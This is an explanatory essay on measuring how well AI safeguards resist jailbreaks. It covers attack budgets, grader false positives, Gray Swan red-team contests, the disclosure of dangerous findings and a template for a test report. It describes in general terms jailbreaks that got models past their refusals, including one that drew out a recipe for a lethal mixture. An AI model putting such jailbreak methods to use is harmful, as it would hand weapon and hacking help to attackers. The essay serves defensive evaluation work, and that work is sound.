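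Results will still vary somewhat when the attacks are identical. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that scores on its safeguard test change from day to day, which is evidence that companies keep modifying their safeguards. Results for a hosted model therefore need a date as well as a version number.

Large budgets also make false successes more likely, because the judge can make a mistake on every try. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of safe answers, and its errors are independent, it will report at least one success in 87% of 100-try attacks on a model that never fails. OpenAI makes a similar point about its own adaptive test, where both the model and the grader have to withstand every attack at high budgets. A person should therefore confirm each success before it counts.

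### Contests that supply private benchmarks

Gray Swan draws the attacks for its private benchmarks from its public contests. It has held 19 of these contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

Contests can fill a grid too. In a month-long contest that Gray Swan ran with AISI, the designers chose 22 anonymous models and 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and the contestants chose how to attack the models to produce that behaviour. This made 968 combinations of model and behaviour. Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts and 62,000 successes, an average of about 1,860 attempts and 64 successes per combination.

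This also partly answers the objection that adaptive tests cost too much. The prizes came to $171,800, or less than $3 per successful attack, excluding staff and computing costs. Seven hours of expert time is also cheap compared with developing a leading model. Testing every cell this way would be expensive, which is a good reason to run the grid first.

Contestants vary greatly in skill or persistence. In one set of totals on Gray Swan's tracker, only 1,179 of 4,508 attackers broke any model, and those who did averaged 133 successes each. A small red team recruited at random could easily include nobody who would succeed, so a report that "four testers found nothing" means little without some evidence of what those testers can do. Asking them to attack an older model with known weaknesses would help show this.

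The tracker's misuse scores give the chance of success in one attempt. In December 2026, its score for biological misuse was 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% for Gemini 4 Neon. These figures help compare models but don't show how long a persistent attacker would need. Plotting the chance of success against the number of attempts would be more informative, and Gray Swan's contests should provide plenty of data for this.

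Funding may affect a contest's independence. Gray Swan's *Latest News* announced a contest in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes, which the company offered with leading AI labs. Hiding the models' names from contestants prevents some kinds of favouritism, but a sponsor could still influence which harms or access methods a contest includes, so organisers should say who chose them.

### Dangerous findings

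A successful test may produce instructions for a weapon and a prompt that anybody could reuse. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes an AISI attack that made a model give a recipe for a lethal mixture. The newspaper agreed not to name the model.

Testers can reduce the danger by using tasks that resemble the harmful ones. With CyberGym, for example, OpenAI could test without attacking anybody whether a jailbreak gave access to hacking skills and how much it damaged the model's abilities. With blocking turned off, GPT-5.6 solved 83.0% of the tasks under the best jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so that jailbreak barely reduced the model's capability.

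Testers usually tell the developer first and publish only the type of attack, the effort and the result. This protects the public, but readers then have to trust the tester, and a developer can announce a repair that nobody has checked. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI updated its safeguards for GPT-5.5, AISI couldn't verify the final version. The people who found a jailbreak should therefore test the repair, including against variations on the original attack. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

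### What a report should state

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a 2019 paper by Nicholas Carlini and other researchers on image classifiers, provides a checklist for this kind of work. The checklist includes a precise threat model, adaptive attacks and several checks that the attacks are working. For example, an attack should succeed more often when the limits on the attacker are loosened. Evaluators can easily apply the same check to language models by plotting the success rate against the number of tries or hours the attacker gets.

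More recently, *STREAM* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what developers disclose about tests of dangerous capabilities, initially in chemistry and biology. The standard, written in consultation with 23 experts, covers what a test measures, how the developer ran it and how the results affected decisions.

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a proposal from the research organisation GovAI, recommends shared benchmarks with separate results for each category of biological risk and for harmless requests. Developers would also report how easily people can bypass the safeguards and how well the model performs afterwards. They would do this for each major way of offering the model, since its safeguards may differ between platforms, and would reassess the safeguards when new findings emerge.

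The proposal fits a staged evaluation well because it calls for both grid-like results and evidence of effort. It also outlines combined "safeguard levels" for judging whether a product is adequately protected against different kinds of attacker. These would be easier to use than a long table, but the easiest successful route should limit the level, so that a good score for one safeguard can't hide an easy way around all of them.

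The table shows what a short report on an imaginary model might contain.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A customer with a chat window who wants help with a weapon and can't edit the system message |
| Budget | 20 tries per request in the grid, then 40 hours for each of four experts |
| Stopping rule | Each expert stops at the first confirmed universal jailbreak or after 40 hours |
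| Worst cell | Weapons under role-play: unsafe answers to 11 of 60 new requests on the first try (18%, 95% interval 11% to 30%) |
| Not tested | Images, prefilling, languages other than English and attacks across several accounts |

Testers should set the stopping rule before they begin. If a developer keeps repairing a model and ends the test as soon as one round finds nothing, the last round will make the model look safer than it is.

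The requests for the worst cell need to be new, because the worst of many results is partly due to chance. If all 121 cells in a grid had a true failure rate of 10%, the worst cell would typically show a failure rate of about 29% with 24 requests per cell. The ordinary 95% interval for that result, 15% to 49%, excludes the true rate.

The testers' list of what they left out should be specific enough for another team to use. For example, it could state that nobody tried prefilling, so that the next team can start there. Saying only that further attacks may exist doesn't help, because that is true of every model.
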